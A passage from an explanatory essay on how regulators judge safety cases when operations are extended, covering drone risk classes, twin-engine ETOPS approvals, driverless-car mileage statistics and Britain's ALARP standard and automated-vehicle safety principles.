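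The drone also needs a better way to avoid other aircraft. In class b a rapid descent is often enough, while class c requires more dependable equipment to help the pilot detect other aircraft. Another step covers the ground beyond the planned flight area, where a drone that flies off could crash. For this drone, that ground extends 5.4 kilometres out, the distance it flies in three minutes at top speed. At SAIL III, the basic level of protection against a fly-away is enough only if no crowd of more than about 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the flight area. A suburb may have a stadium that draws a crowd of that size, which the villages may never have had nearby.

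Small details can also make the scores jump. For flights this low, EASA suggests a population map with squares 200 metres wide. A square with 240 residents has a density of 6,000 people per square kilometre, so a single apartment block can move the whole route into the next band. Without a parachute, the final ground risk class would then be 6 and the SAIL would be V, which requires a type certificate, the kind of design approval that crewed aircraft have. The company could fly around the block or offer the authority better data. The consultancy Egis warns in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that the new method can still inflate the SAIL artificially and make approval difficult to obtain.

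A company could also choose the wrong row by relying on the label "sparsely populated", which the British text uses for places with up to 50 people per square kilometre, not 500. The British and EU rules may diverge further. Unmanned Airspace reports that the CAA's 2026 revision lets operators lower the ground risk class by enforcing a speed limit through software or hardware, whereas EASA uses the highest speed the drone can reach. The change would not help this company, because the drone's width already puts it in the higher size band.

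### Where the case goes wrong

Companies often build the new case by copying the old one, and the last column of the scores shows why this is risky. The villages scored SAIL III because few people and aircraft were around, while the suburb gets the same score because of a parachute and a traffic survey showing quiet airspace, neither of which appears in the baseline case. Because the scores match, most of the old documents seem to fit, but a copy with only the maps changed would lack the evidence that the suburb's score depends on.

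A standard method can encourage this because every applicant answers the same questions, and EASA warns operators not to use SORA as a checklist. Some hazards are also missing from SORA. For example, it does not yet cover collisions between two drones. That gap hardly matters over villages served by one delivery company, but it would matter over a suburb served by two.

Operators can also miss a hazard because they don't know the new setting. In 2021 Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, paused deliveries in a suburb of Canberra after nesting ravens attacked its drones. A resident who had walked there in spring might have foreseen this hazard, which an analysis of every motor, battery and software failure would have missed. Operators therefore have good reason to consult local people before choosing controls, and to begin with a few flights.

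In other cases, the company has considered the setting but designed for a simpler version of it. The drone's wind limit may come from tests over open ground, while gusts between buildings are stronger and change direction. EASA points out that census-based population maps can show shops, parks and industrial areas as empty, although crowds may fill them for part of the day. Obstacles also move. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A crane can appear on a route a week after a careful survey. From SAIL III upwards, EASA expects operators to have a way of checking continuously that their safety measures are still appropriate.

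### Writing down the doubts

Such mistakes are easy to make when everyone on the team is collecting reasons why the drone is safe and nobody is assigned to look for reasons why it might not be. Safety engineers call reasons of the second kind "defeaters", a term borrowed from philosophy. Some defeaters count directly against a claim. If the parachute release draws power from the same battery as the motors, that counts against the claim that a falling drone rarely kills anyone. Other defeaters weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the parachute was tested in calm air, it may still work between tall buildings, but the tests are poor evidence that it does.

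Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that they proposed in 2020. The people building a case record each defeater, or doubt, at the point in the argument where it applies, and investigate it. They may find evidence that refutes it, or have to change the design or narrow the claim. A separate battery for the parachute would deal with the doubt about power. But if the parachute needs 25 metres to open, no further test will make it work while the drone hovers 15 metres above a lawn. The company would have to limit the claim to the flight between stops and find another control for the delivery. Any remaining doubt stays in the case, with the reasons for thinking it too small to matter.

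Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence more strictly, by how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. By that test, thousands of safe hours over fields are weak evidence, like the ferry company's summer record, because both would be likely even if the new operation were unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for doubts to continue until no credible new information would change the decision. This demanding standard is hardest to meet in an unfamiliar place, where the operator knows least about what it may have missed.

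The method depends on the team making an honest effort to find doubts. Critics say safety cases invite biased reasoning, and a team under pressure can fill its list with doubts it has already answered. Someone outside the team should add to the list, and the authority should be suspicious of a case with no open doubts. So far, support for Assurance 2.0 comes mostly from worked examples rather than comparisons of accident records.

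Even so, the record is useful for extensions. While preparing the original case, the company's staff may have noted that a drone could fall on someone, then dismissed the doubt because the fields below were nearly always empty. If they kept that entry, whoever plans the suburban service can search for every doubt the team dismissed because of conditions in the villages. That search would give them much of the list of broken assumptions that the new case has to start from.

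## When past experience counts as evidence: twin-engine flights far from airports

A ferry's summer crossings are weak evidence about how safely it would run in winter, but regulators have extended some operations largely because of their record. The clearest example is the twin-engine airliner. In 1953, American rules kept such airliners within an hour of an airport. These aircraft now fly some routes on which the nearest airport is more than three hours away.

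Twin-engine flights far from airports are called ETOPS flights, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations". If one engine stops, the plane can fly safely on the other to the nearest suitable airport, and pilots call this a diversion. The danger is that the remaining engine also stops on the way, which is more likely the longer the diversion takes.

### From one hour to more than three

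*Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the restriction to 1936, when an airline using aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along its route. The 60-minute rule of 1953 covered aircraft with two or three engines, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

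The 60-minute limit is applied as the distance the aircraft would fly in that time on one engine in still air. For a modern twin, that is roughly 400 nautical miles (740 kilometres). A direct flight from New York to London goes well beyond this distance from an airport in mid-Atlantic, so a twin had to take a more northerly route, towards Greenland and Iceland.

In 1977 the FAA let some twin-engine aircraft fly up to 75 minutes from an airport over the Caribbean. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in June 1985 so that airlines could fly twins from the United States to Europe, and to 180 minutes in December 1988. According to the FaA (2007), the 180-minute limit opened most of the world to twins, apart from the South Polar region, a small part of the South Pacific and, in some winter weather, the area around the North Pole. From 2000 airlines could fly twins up to 207 minutes from an airport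 in the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route.

The 2007 rule turned two decades of special permissions into regulation and allowed diversions of 240 minutes or more in certain remote areas. Airlines must still plan to stay within 180 minutes where they can, because the FAA accepts that a longer diversion may add risk.

### One approval for the aircraft, another for the airline

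An engine can stop because of a design flaw or a mechanic's mistake, so the FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately.

The manufacturer shows that the aircraft's systems can support a long diversion. For example, the aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electricity and equipment that can hold back a cargo fire for 15 minutes longer than the diversion lasts. The manufacturer also presents a service record. Under the current rule, the FAA's *Appendix K to Part 25*, aircraft of that type with that type of engine must normally have flown 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Each hour a twin flies counts as two engine-hours, so 34 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about a year to reach that total. These hours can come from ordinary flights near airports.

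The manufacturer lists every in-flight shutdown, looks for the cause and works out how to prevent a repeat. The remedies go into a document that sets the parts, maintenance and procedures for extended flights, and airlines have to follow it. The FAA also limits the rate of shutdowns, averaged over the past 12 months:

| Longest diversion | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, worldwide | What the airline normally needs first |
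|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with remedies that should bring the rate down to 0.02 | 12 months of flying that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of flights at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes |

A rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours, or almost six years of continuous running. The FAA keeps this rate for the 207-minute exception in the North Pacific because it regards the exception as a 180-minute operation with occasional relief from that limit.

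The year at 120 minutes let regulators observe the aircraft and the airline on real ocean routes before either flew farther from an airport. Under the 1988 guidance, an aircraft type that began 120-minute operations with a rate near 0.05 had to complete a year of them before it became eligible for 180 minutes. The FAA can shorten an airline's year if it accepts other experience as equivalent, but the airline must still complete at least one validation flight.

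A quarter of a million hours gives only a rough estimate of a fleet's shutdown rate. At a true rate of 0.02, a fleet should have about five shutdowns in that time. If it has five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.006 to 0.047, so the rate could be far below the 180-minute limit or barely within the 120-minute one. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, acknowledges that rates are typically unstable until a fleet has 1 or 2 million engine-hours, and recommends looking at individual events until then. Under its original 1985 guidance, the FAA had approved aircraft without a set rate. Its staff reviewed the problems that arose in service and required remedies. Much of the scheme's value therefore probably came from investigating the causes of shutdowns, which a count of safe hours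 cannot replace.

If an aircraft type's worldwide shutdown rate rises above its limit after approval, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it, and it can order changes or withdraw the approval. Each airline also monitors the rate for its own fleet, but one shutdown can distort the rate in a small fleet. In the FAA's example, 100 twins that each fly ten hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01. A fleet of ten would exceed that limit after one shutdown and stay above it for a year. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It looks for a common fault in the airline's maintenance or procedures, and if it finds one, it may shorten the permitted diversion time until the airline corrects the fault.

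### Why a lower shutdown rate allows a longer diversion

The FAA used a relative risk model to justify the 180-minute limit, and it developed a new version for the 2007 rule. The new version compares flights by an index:

*index = route length × average distance to an airport × (shutdown rate)²*

The index squares the shutdown rate because both engines have to fail. In the FAA's example, a route is 5,500 nautical miles long, the average distance to an airport is 800 nautical miles and the shutdown rate is 0.02, which gives an index of 1,760. That number means nothing by itself, but the FAA considered the safety record of existing flights excellent, so it looked for changes that would keep the index the same. If the shutdown rate halves to 0.01, the index falls to a quarter of its value, so the average distance to an airport could rise to 3,200 nautical miles before the index returned to 1,760.

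The FAA concluded that engine reliability need no longer limit the length of a diversion once the rate of in-flight shutdowns was down to 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, and it set no stricter rate for longer diversions. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one.

A simple illustration, which is not the FAA's own, turns the index into a probability. Suppose a twin flies for 10 hours and its engines fail independently of each other. The chance that either engine stops is about 2 × rate × flight hours, and the chance that the other one then stops during the diversion is about rate × diversion hours. Multiplying them gives the chance of losing both:

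*2 × rate² × flight hours × diversion hours*

At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a 2-hour diversion, the calculated risk is 10 in 100 million flights. At 0.02 shutdowns and 3 hours, it is 2.4 in 100 million. The calculated risk therefore fell by about three quarters between the two limits, even though the permitted diversion was 50% longer. At 0.01 shutdowns, a 12-hour diversion would carry the same calculated risk as a 3-hour diversion at 0.02.

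### When both engines stop for the same reason

This multiplication works only if the engines fail independently. Suppose that, at the 0.02 rate, one shutdown in every thousand has a cause that stops both engines. On a 10-hour flight the chance of such a double failure is about 4 in 10 million, roughly 17 times the figure for independent failures. If shared causes keep the same share of shutdowns, halving the shutdown rate only halves the risk from them, while it cuts the risk from independent failures to a quarter.

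The FAA regards shared causes, failures that spread from one engine to the next, and running out of fuel as the biggest threats to long flights. Extra engines give little protection against them. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics incorrectly installed the metal-particle detectors on them. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. A failure can spread when one engine stops and a worn engine then fails under the extra load. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus leaked fuel over the Atlantic without its crew realising what was wrong. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided for about 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores.

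Airlines and manufacturers address these causes directly. Airlines avoid servicing both engines during the same visit. When they can't, a different mechanic works on each engine or a second qualified person supervises. New airliners with two pilots must have an alert that warns of a fuel shortage while there is still enough fuel to divert. The formula includes none of these measures, and the record of shutdowns of one engine would hardly show whether they work.

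The measured rate can also leave out a dangerous event. On 17 January 2008, a Boeing 777 from Beijing lost most of the thrust from both engines within seconds as it approached Heathrow, and came down short of the runway. Everyone survived. British investigators concluded that ice had come loose in the fuel system and restricted the flow to both engines. The type had been in service for more than 12 years. Neither engine stopped completely, so neither would have counted as a shutdown under the FAA's definition.

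As engines improved, other emergencies far from an airport became relatively more important. Cargo and baggage fires occur about once every 10 million flight hours, and Aviation Today's *Safety ETOPS Revisited* (2003) suggested that electrical fires might threaten long flights more than engine failures do. A loss of cabin pressure forces an aircraft down to thicker air, where it burns more fuel. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If it lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, it could reach neither its destination nor its starting point at 10,000 feet. Aircraft with more than two engines had flown such routes for decades before the 2007 rule first required airlines to carry fuel for this situation on passenger flights.

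### How much credit the approval scheme deserves

Airlines worldwide operated fewer than 1,000 extended twin-engine flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates were 0.01 or lower.

The FAA attributes much of this improvement to its own requirements. This is plausible, because a manufacturer that wanted to sell twins for ocean routes had to find out why engines stopped and prevent it from happening again. Ordinary certification rules require an aircraft to survive a shutdown safely, so some earlier designers had not made preventing shutdowns a major goal. The advisory group that drafted the 2003 proposal wrote that making prevention a major goal had an "enormous effect" on reliability.

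But engines were already improving. Regulators opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine aircraft because a new generation of reliable ones had arrived, and airlines would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway, since a shutdown can force a diversion, strand passengers and require an expensive repair. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft became more reliable too. The FAA attributes this partly to shared leasing pools, in which owners maintain every engine to the extended-flight standard so that airlines can swap them between fleets. That explanation is reasonable, but it means there was no clean comparison group. The scheme probably sped up the improvement, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

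### The Boeing 777 and the missing year

In the early 1990s Boeing wanted its new 777 to fly 180-minute routes from its first day in service. The usual path would have required 250,000 engine-hours of service experience, which a new aircraft could not have. The FAA wrote special conditions that replaced this experience with design work and testing, an approach known as early ETOPS. It approved the 777 for 180 minutes in May 1995, about a week before the first commercial flight.

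Boeing reviewed problems on its earlier airliners and showed how the 777's design would prevent them. The FAA considers this step so important that it doesn't let a company use the early method if it has never built an airliner. Boeing also had to design the engines and their surrounding systems to prevent shutdowns, test any technology that was new to it, and check that its maintenance instructions worked in practice.

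Engineers ran each type of engine through 3,000 cycles on a test stand, repeatedly starting it, taking it to high power and shutting it down. They tested it inside its complete housing because pipes and accessories can fail as well as the engine core. The original conditions also required 1,000 flight cycles with the aircraft, but the FAA (2003) later replaced that requirement with a demonstration of long flights and diversions. A system for reporting and correcting problems continued after the 777 entered service.

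European authorities did not accept that this could replace a year of airline service. They initially approved the 777 for 120 minutes and required European airlines to complete a year of trouble-free flights at that limit before going to 180. Their caution was understandable, because a test programme covers the problems engineers think of, while airline service also exposes aircraft to hurried mechanics, unfamiliar airports, bad weather and slow wear.

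Later evidence partly supported both sides. The FAA reviewed the 3,000-cycle tests of the three original engine types and found that more inspection and analysis of the test engines could have revealed most of the 777's early engine failures. Engineers who took the test engines apart had already recorded some of the conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions. The tests could therefore substitute for much of the missing experience, but no one had made full use of the results before the 777 carried passengers. The current rule requires the manufacturer to take the test engine apart completely and resolve every potential cause of a shutdown that it finds.

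Manufacturers can now also combine the two methods. With 15,000 engine-hours of service, a small fraction of the usual amount, an applicant may replace the most demanding flight tests with a simpler test but must still complete the rest of the early programme.

### When experience carries over

Regulators could use ordinary flights as evidence about ocean flights because engine shutdowns are easy to count and common enough to measure, though rare on any one flight. Fleets also accumulated hours quickly, and an approved list of parts and procedures kept the aircraft similar to the ones that had produced the record. General Electric pointed out that a good fleet average could hide a group of engines with unreliable parts from another supplier. The FAA replied that parts from other suppliers have to meet the same standards and that it monitors their failures.

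Engineers also understood how the old risk related to the new one. A cruising engine runs in the same thin, cold air whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three, so its shutdown rate is relevant to both. But when the airport is farther away, the remaining engine has to work harder at a lower altitude for longer during a diversion. Manufacturers therefore have to fly diversions with one engine off before they get approval.

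A dispute over ice on the wings shows the limits of the same reasoning. In the winter of 1992, Canadian researchers measured icing off Newfoundland. Airbus argued from their results that prolonged heavy icing was virtually impossible during a diversion, and objected to the FAA's proposed design requirements. The FAA accepted the data for the North Atlantic but would not apply them to the Arctic, the Antarctic and the southern oceans, where it expected extended flights to increase and where the same aircraft might meet different weather.

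### Harms too rare to count

Nobody has shown by direct observation that twins lose both engines as rarely as the formula predicts. At 1,000 flights a day, it would take more than 300 years without a double failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 2.4 in 100 million. The regulators avoided this wait by measuring how often single engines shut down and calculating the risk of a double failure from that. Where no such calculation is possible, an operator has to rely on the absence of the harm itself, which is much weaker evidence.

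The rule of thumb used for the ferry, three divided by the number of safe trips, is called the "rule of three". If a serious event happens at a constant rate *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so driving *n* miles without a serious event rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/*n*.

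California's rules for driverless cars include a minimum test mileage. Suppose a company tests a car for 25,000 miles on a new type of road without a crash. That record rules out only crash rates above about one per 8,300 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, so the car could crash dozens of times as often as they do and still have produced a clean record by luck. The same arithmetic limits what a run of harmless answers can show about an AI model.

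In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars had no higher death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

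"Driving to Safety" estimated how long self-driving cars would take to cover enough miles when test fleets were small, and commercial services now cover distances much faster. Less severe harms also require far fewer miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to match the human injury rate in 2016. But after an extension, almost none of the earlier miles may count as evidence. Miles driven on city streets may provide little evidence about high-speed merging, and a major software update can weaken the evidence from the previous version.

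Companies can look for warning signs that occur more often than deaths, such as hard braking or near-collisions. These would be most useful if they predicted deaths as reliably as single engine shutdowns predict independent double failures. Engineers can calculate the chance of two independent engine failures by multiplying the chance of each, but they have no comparably simple formula for estimating deaths on a freeway from near misses on city streets.

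## How safe the extended operation must be

To decide whether an operator may use a new route, the regulator needs both an estimate of the risk and an acceptance standard, which is the level of safety that the safety case must show. Some standards are fixed numbers, and others compare the new operation with an existing one or with a human. Under the main British standard, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

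### As low as reasonably practicable

That British standard is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can refuse a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

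HSE expects the operator to follow recognised good practice, or to show that its alternative works at least as well. In most cases this requires no calculation.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also sets outer limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and HSE does not usually require further reduction. Between these levels, the operator may go ahead only if the risk is ALARP.

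The upper limits are lenient. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the risk faced by the most exposed groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The risk for British construction workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite", so the duty to keep reducing the risk usually determines how safe an operation must be.

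### Working out what is grossly disproportionate

Suppose the ferry company's regulator applied these rules to the winter route. The company plans 400 crossings each winter and estimates the chance of a capsize at 1 in 4 million per crossing. A capsize would kill 100 of the 150 people on board. A commuter who makes 200 of the crossings then has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 30,000, which is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

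The company is considering a second evacuation slide, which would save half the people who would otherwise die. Over 20 years, capsizes would kill 0.2 people on average (8,000 crossings × 1 in 4 million × 100 deaths), so the slide would prevent 0.1 deaths.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. Officials use such figures to value small reductions in risk spread over many people, and do not mean them as the price of any particular person's life. The benefit of the slide is therefore:

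*0.1 deaths × £2,264,000 = £226,400*

If the slide costs £400,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, however, the company must first multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor. HSE has no fixed formula for this factor, but its nuclear inspectors have started from 2 for low risks to the public, 10 for high risks to the public and up to 3 for risks to workers. The company would have to spend up to £452,800 with a factor of 2 and up to £2.26 million with a factor of 10, so it must buy the slide in either case.

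The amount an owner must spend to prevent a very rare accident can be surprisingly small. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. At the current value of preventing a death, counting deaths alone and using a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would have to spend at most about £113,000 over the plant's 25-year life to eliminate the risk. This is one reason HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete argument. The owner cannot use one to justify poor engineering or a risk above the limit, and can depart from good practice only for something at least as effective.

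The method leaves a lot to judgement, and companies don't all apply it in the same way. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, reported in 2025 that the industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently.

The operator has not yet built anything for an extension, so precautions are often cheap to include in the design. HSE accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards, by contrast, may not be reasonably practicable. Its advice on new housing near chemical plants follows this reasoning. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. Refusing permission costs little compared with altering homes where people already live. Similarly, a regulator can fairly set a stricter standard for a new route than for one that people already depend on.

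### Fixed targets and "at least as safe as now"

A fixed numerical target gives every applicant the same figure to meet. SORA, the risk assessment method for drones, aims at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and the FAA sets maximum engine shutdown rates for twin-engine airliners. But an operator that meets a target has no obligation under it to do more, even if a cheap precaution would make the operation safer. The applicant also has to estimate its own risk, and HSE warns that an estimate from past accidents can mislead if the sample is too small or too narrow.

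Under an equivalence standard, the new operation must be at least as safe as an existing one. This approach is attractive because nobody has to state how many deaths are acceptable. French rules for railways and metros have long included such a test, which engineers call GAME, from the French for "overall at least equivalent". The FAA similarly used its index for twin-engine flights to hold the calculated risk at the level of routes with an excellent record.

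But the result depends heavily on which comparison the regulator chooses. The winter ferry may never be as safe as the summer ferry, but if islanders now cross in small fishing boats, it could easily be safer than those, even without the second slide. A regulator who compared it with the fishing boats would approve it even though ALARP would require the company to improve it.

### The careful and competent driver

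The obvious comparison for a driverless car is a human driver, and Britain has tried to describe what kind of driver that should be. California's rules refer to an "unreasonable risk" without defining it.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) published the draft in June. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

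A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had suggested two other standards: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and one who is safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on how much safer. The department chose "careful and competent" as a minimum. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would delay the benefits and go beyond a planned UN regulation, which uses almost the same wording as "careful and competent".

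Under the ten draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave in a way that other road users can predict
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
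8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate

The last two matter most for an extension. The tenth also requires any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. British motorways have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a car that crashed as rarely on a motorway as careful drivers do in a city could still be much worse than careful drivers on that motorway.

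### Behaviour or numbers

None of the principles sets a numerical target, although some people had asked for one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, that risk varies between types of road, and that local collision records are not always reliable. Collision figures also become available too late to inform the first decision.

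The objection about data is strong, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation for American roads showed. British roads are safer, with 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to Road Safety GB's *Data shows slight fall in road deaths in 2024*. A company would therefore need even more miles without a death, about 640 million. Careful drivers presumably have a lower rate still, but the official statistics don't separate their miles from everyone else's.

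techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the draft on this point. The trade association calls the standard "genuinely demanding" and prefers behaviours to numerical targets, but it wants further guidance, flexible application and continued alignment with international rules. Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts object to the wording instead. As Clinch and Chamberlayne explain, the firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft says only that they should "seek to" minimise it. They concede that this may be too ambitious in the early years. They also think that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is a weaker duty than driving carefully and competently. They take no position on numbers.

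Other critics want measurable safety parameters. One respondent complained that the principles lacked them, according to the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Several argued that the public expects far more of driverless cars than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft.

The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but a car could pass every behavioural test and still have a software fault that appears once in 10 million miles. Unlike one person's bad habit, which affects one car, the fault would be in every car in the fleet. It would probably show up only in the record of actual harm.

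Some respondents sensibly proposed judging the design, testing and engineering before approval, and comparing the harm caused by the vehicles with that caused by human drivers once there is enough data. The Act already requires the government to report on the vehicles' performance every year. But the draft gives no figure that would count as failure, so a company and the department could read the same annual report and disagree about whether the cars had met the standard.

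### Offsetting a worse new part

An operator with a good record may ask the regulator to judge it by its average safety across the whole operation, including the extension. Suppose human drivers injure one person per million miles, both in the city and on the motorway. A driverless taxi company drives 10 million city miles a year and injures 5 people, half as many as human drivers would. It then adds 2 million motorway miles a year, on which it injures 4 people, twice as many as human drivers would. Across all 12 million miles it injures 9 people, which is still fewer than the 12 that human drivers would injure.

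The company now injures 9 people over 12 million miles, and human drivers would have injured 12. But if the regulator had refused the extension and people had driven those motorway miles, there would have been 7 injuries: 5 from the taxis in the city and 2 from human drivers on the motorway. The extension causes two extra injuries, but the company's overall average still looks good because its taxis are safer than human drivers in the city.

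The new part should therefore normally meet the standard on its own. The company would have its good city record whether or not it used the motorway, so that record is no reason to accept a worse motorway service. ALARP leads to the same answer, because the company must adopt any reasonably practicable precaution on the motorway however well it drives elsewhere. Offsetting is more defensible when the benefit depends on the extension. For example, if using a short, difficult stretch of motorway let taxis avoid a dangerous country road on the way to an airport, the regulator should compare the two complete journeys.

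### Risk per mile and total harm

A company can make each mile safer and still hurt more people if it drives enough extra miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles a year at the British average of 4.7 deaths per billion miles, or 0.47 deaths a year. If the company then halves the risk per mile and drives ten times as far, its cars will cause 2.35 deaths a year, five times as many.

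Whether anyone is worse off depends on what the extra 900 million miles replace. At the average rate, human drivers would cause 4.23 deaths over that distance.

| What the new miles replace | Change in the fleet's deaths | Deaths avoided elsewhere | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they are extra journeys | +1.88 | 0 | +1.88 |
| Human driving, for half of them | +1.88 | 2.12 | −0.24 |
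| Human driving, for all of them | +1.88 | 4.23 | −2.35 |

The growth saves lives only if more than about 44 per cent of the new miles replace average human driving. Deaths could rise if the new passengers would otherwise have taken the train, which is much safer than a car, or if the taxis drive long distances empty.

The first aim of the British Act therefore concerns how well the vehicles drive, while the second concerns the total harm on British roads compared with what would have happened without them. The department expects vehicles that achieve the first aim to bring about the second, but careful driverless cars could still add to the total harm if they mostly created new traffic.

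Large accidents raise a similar problem. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this limit from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, so it does not apply directly to ships. If it were applied to the winter ferry, a 1 in 10,000 chance of capsizing each year would be within the limit. Tripling the number of crossings would raise that chance to about 1 in 3,300, which exceeds the limit, even though the commuter's own risk would not change.

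Regulators need both a limit on the risk per trip, to protect each passenger, and an estimate of how many people in total the growth is likely to harm. But a simple cap on one company's total harm could stop a safe company from growing while its more dangerous competitors, or human drivers, carried the passengers instead.

### Who bears the new risk

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. In 2024, 692 car occupants and 409 pedestrians died on British roads. If driverless cars cut occupant deaths by a quarter and raised pedestrian deaths by a quarter, about 71 fewer people would die each year overall. But about 102 more pedestrians would die, and they would not have chosen to ride in the cars. The sixth British principle seems to rule this out, although a small increase for one group might not count as "disproportionate".

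Extensions often move risk onto people who gain little from them. The drone company delivers groceries to its customers by flying over neighbours who ordered nothing. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects the difference between accepting a risk at work and having someone else impose it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, also let inspectors raise the disproportion factor for a chemical site near hospital patients or large numbers of children or elderly people, because these groups are harder to evacuate and more vulnerable to the chemicals.

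### When the evidence is thin

Suppose a company has driven 50 million motorway miles without a death. By the rule of three, its true death rate could be as high as 60 per billion miles, almost 13 times the British average for all roads. It could also be far below that average. This record is too short to prove either that the cars are safe enough or that they are dangerous, so the company can go ahead only if the burden of proof is on the regulator.

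A safety case puts that burden on the operator, and ALARP does the same for each precaution. Suppose a stronger hull for the ferry would cost £5 million and prevent 0.1 deaths. The cost is about 22 times the benefit, well above a disproportion factor of 10, so the company could refuse. But if its estimate of the capsize risk might be three times too low, the ratio could be about 7. HSE says inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that cost is not a compelling reason to reject a measure if the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty. The company would have to improve its estimate or reconsider the hull.

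If taken too far, this approach would block every new operation, because an operator can gather some evidence only by operating. HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as proof of safety, but it invokes the precautionary principle only where it has good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. Its staff then construct credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case if the uncertainty is great enough, and set controls as if those scenarios might happen. HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

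The operator can often avoid the problem by narrowing its claim. The ferry company could apply to sail only in waves up to 2 metres until it has evidence for rougher water.

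## Who checks the case, and what review costs

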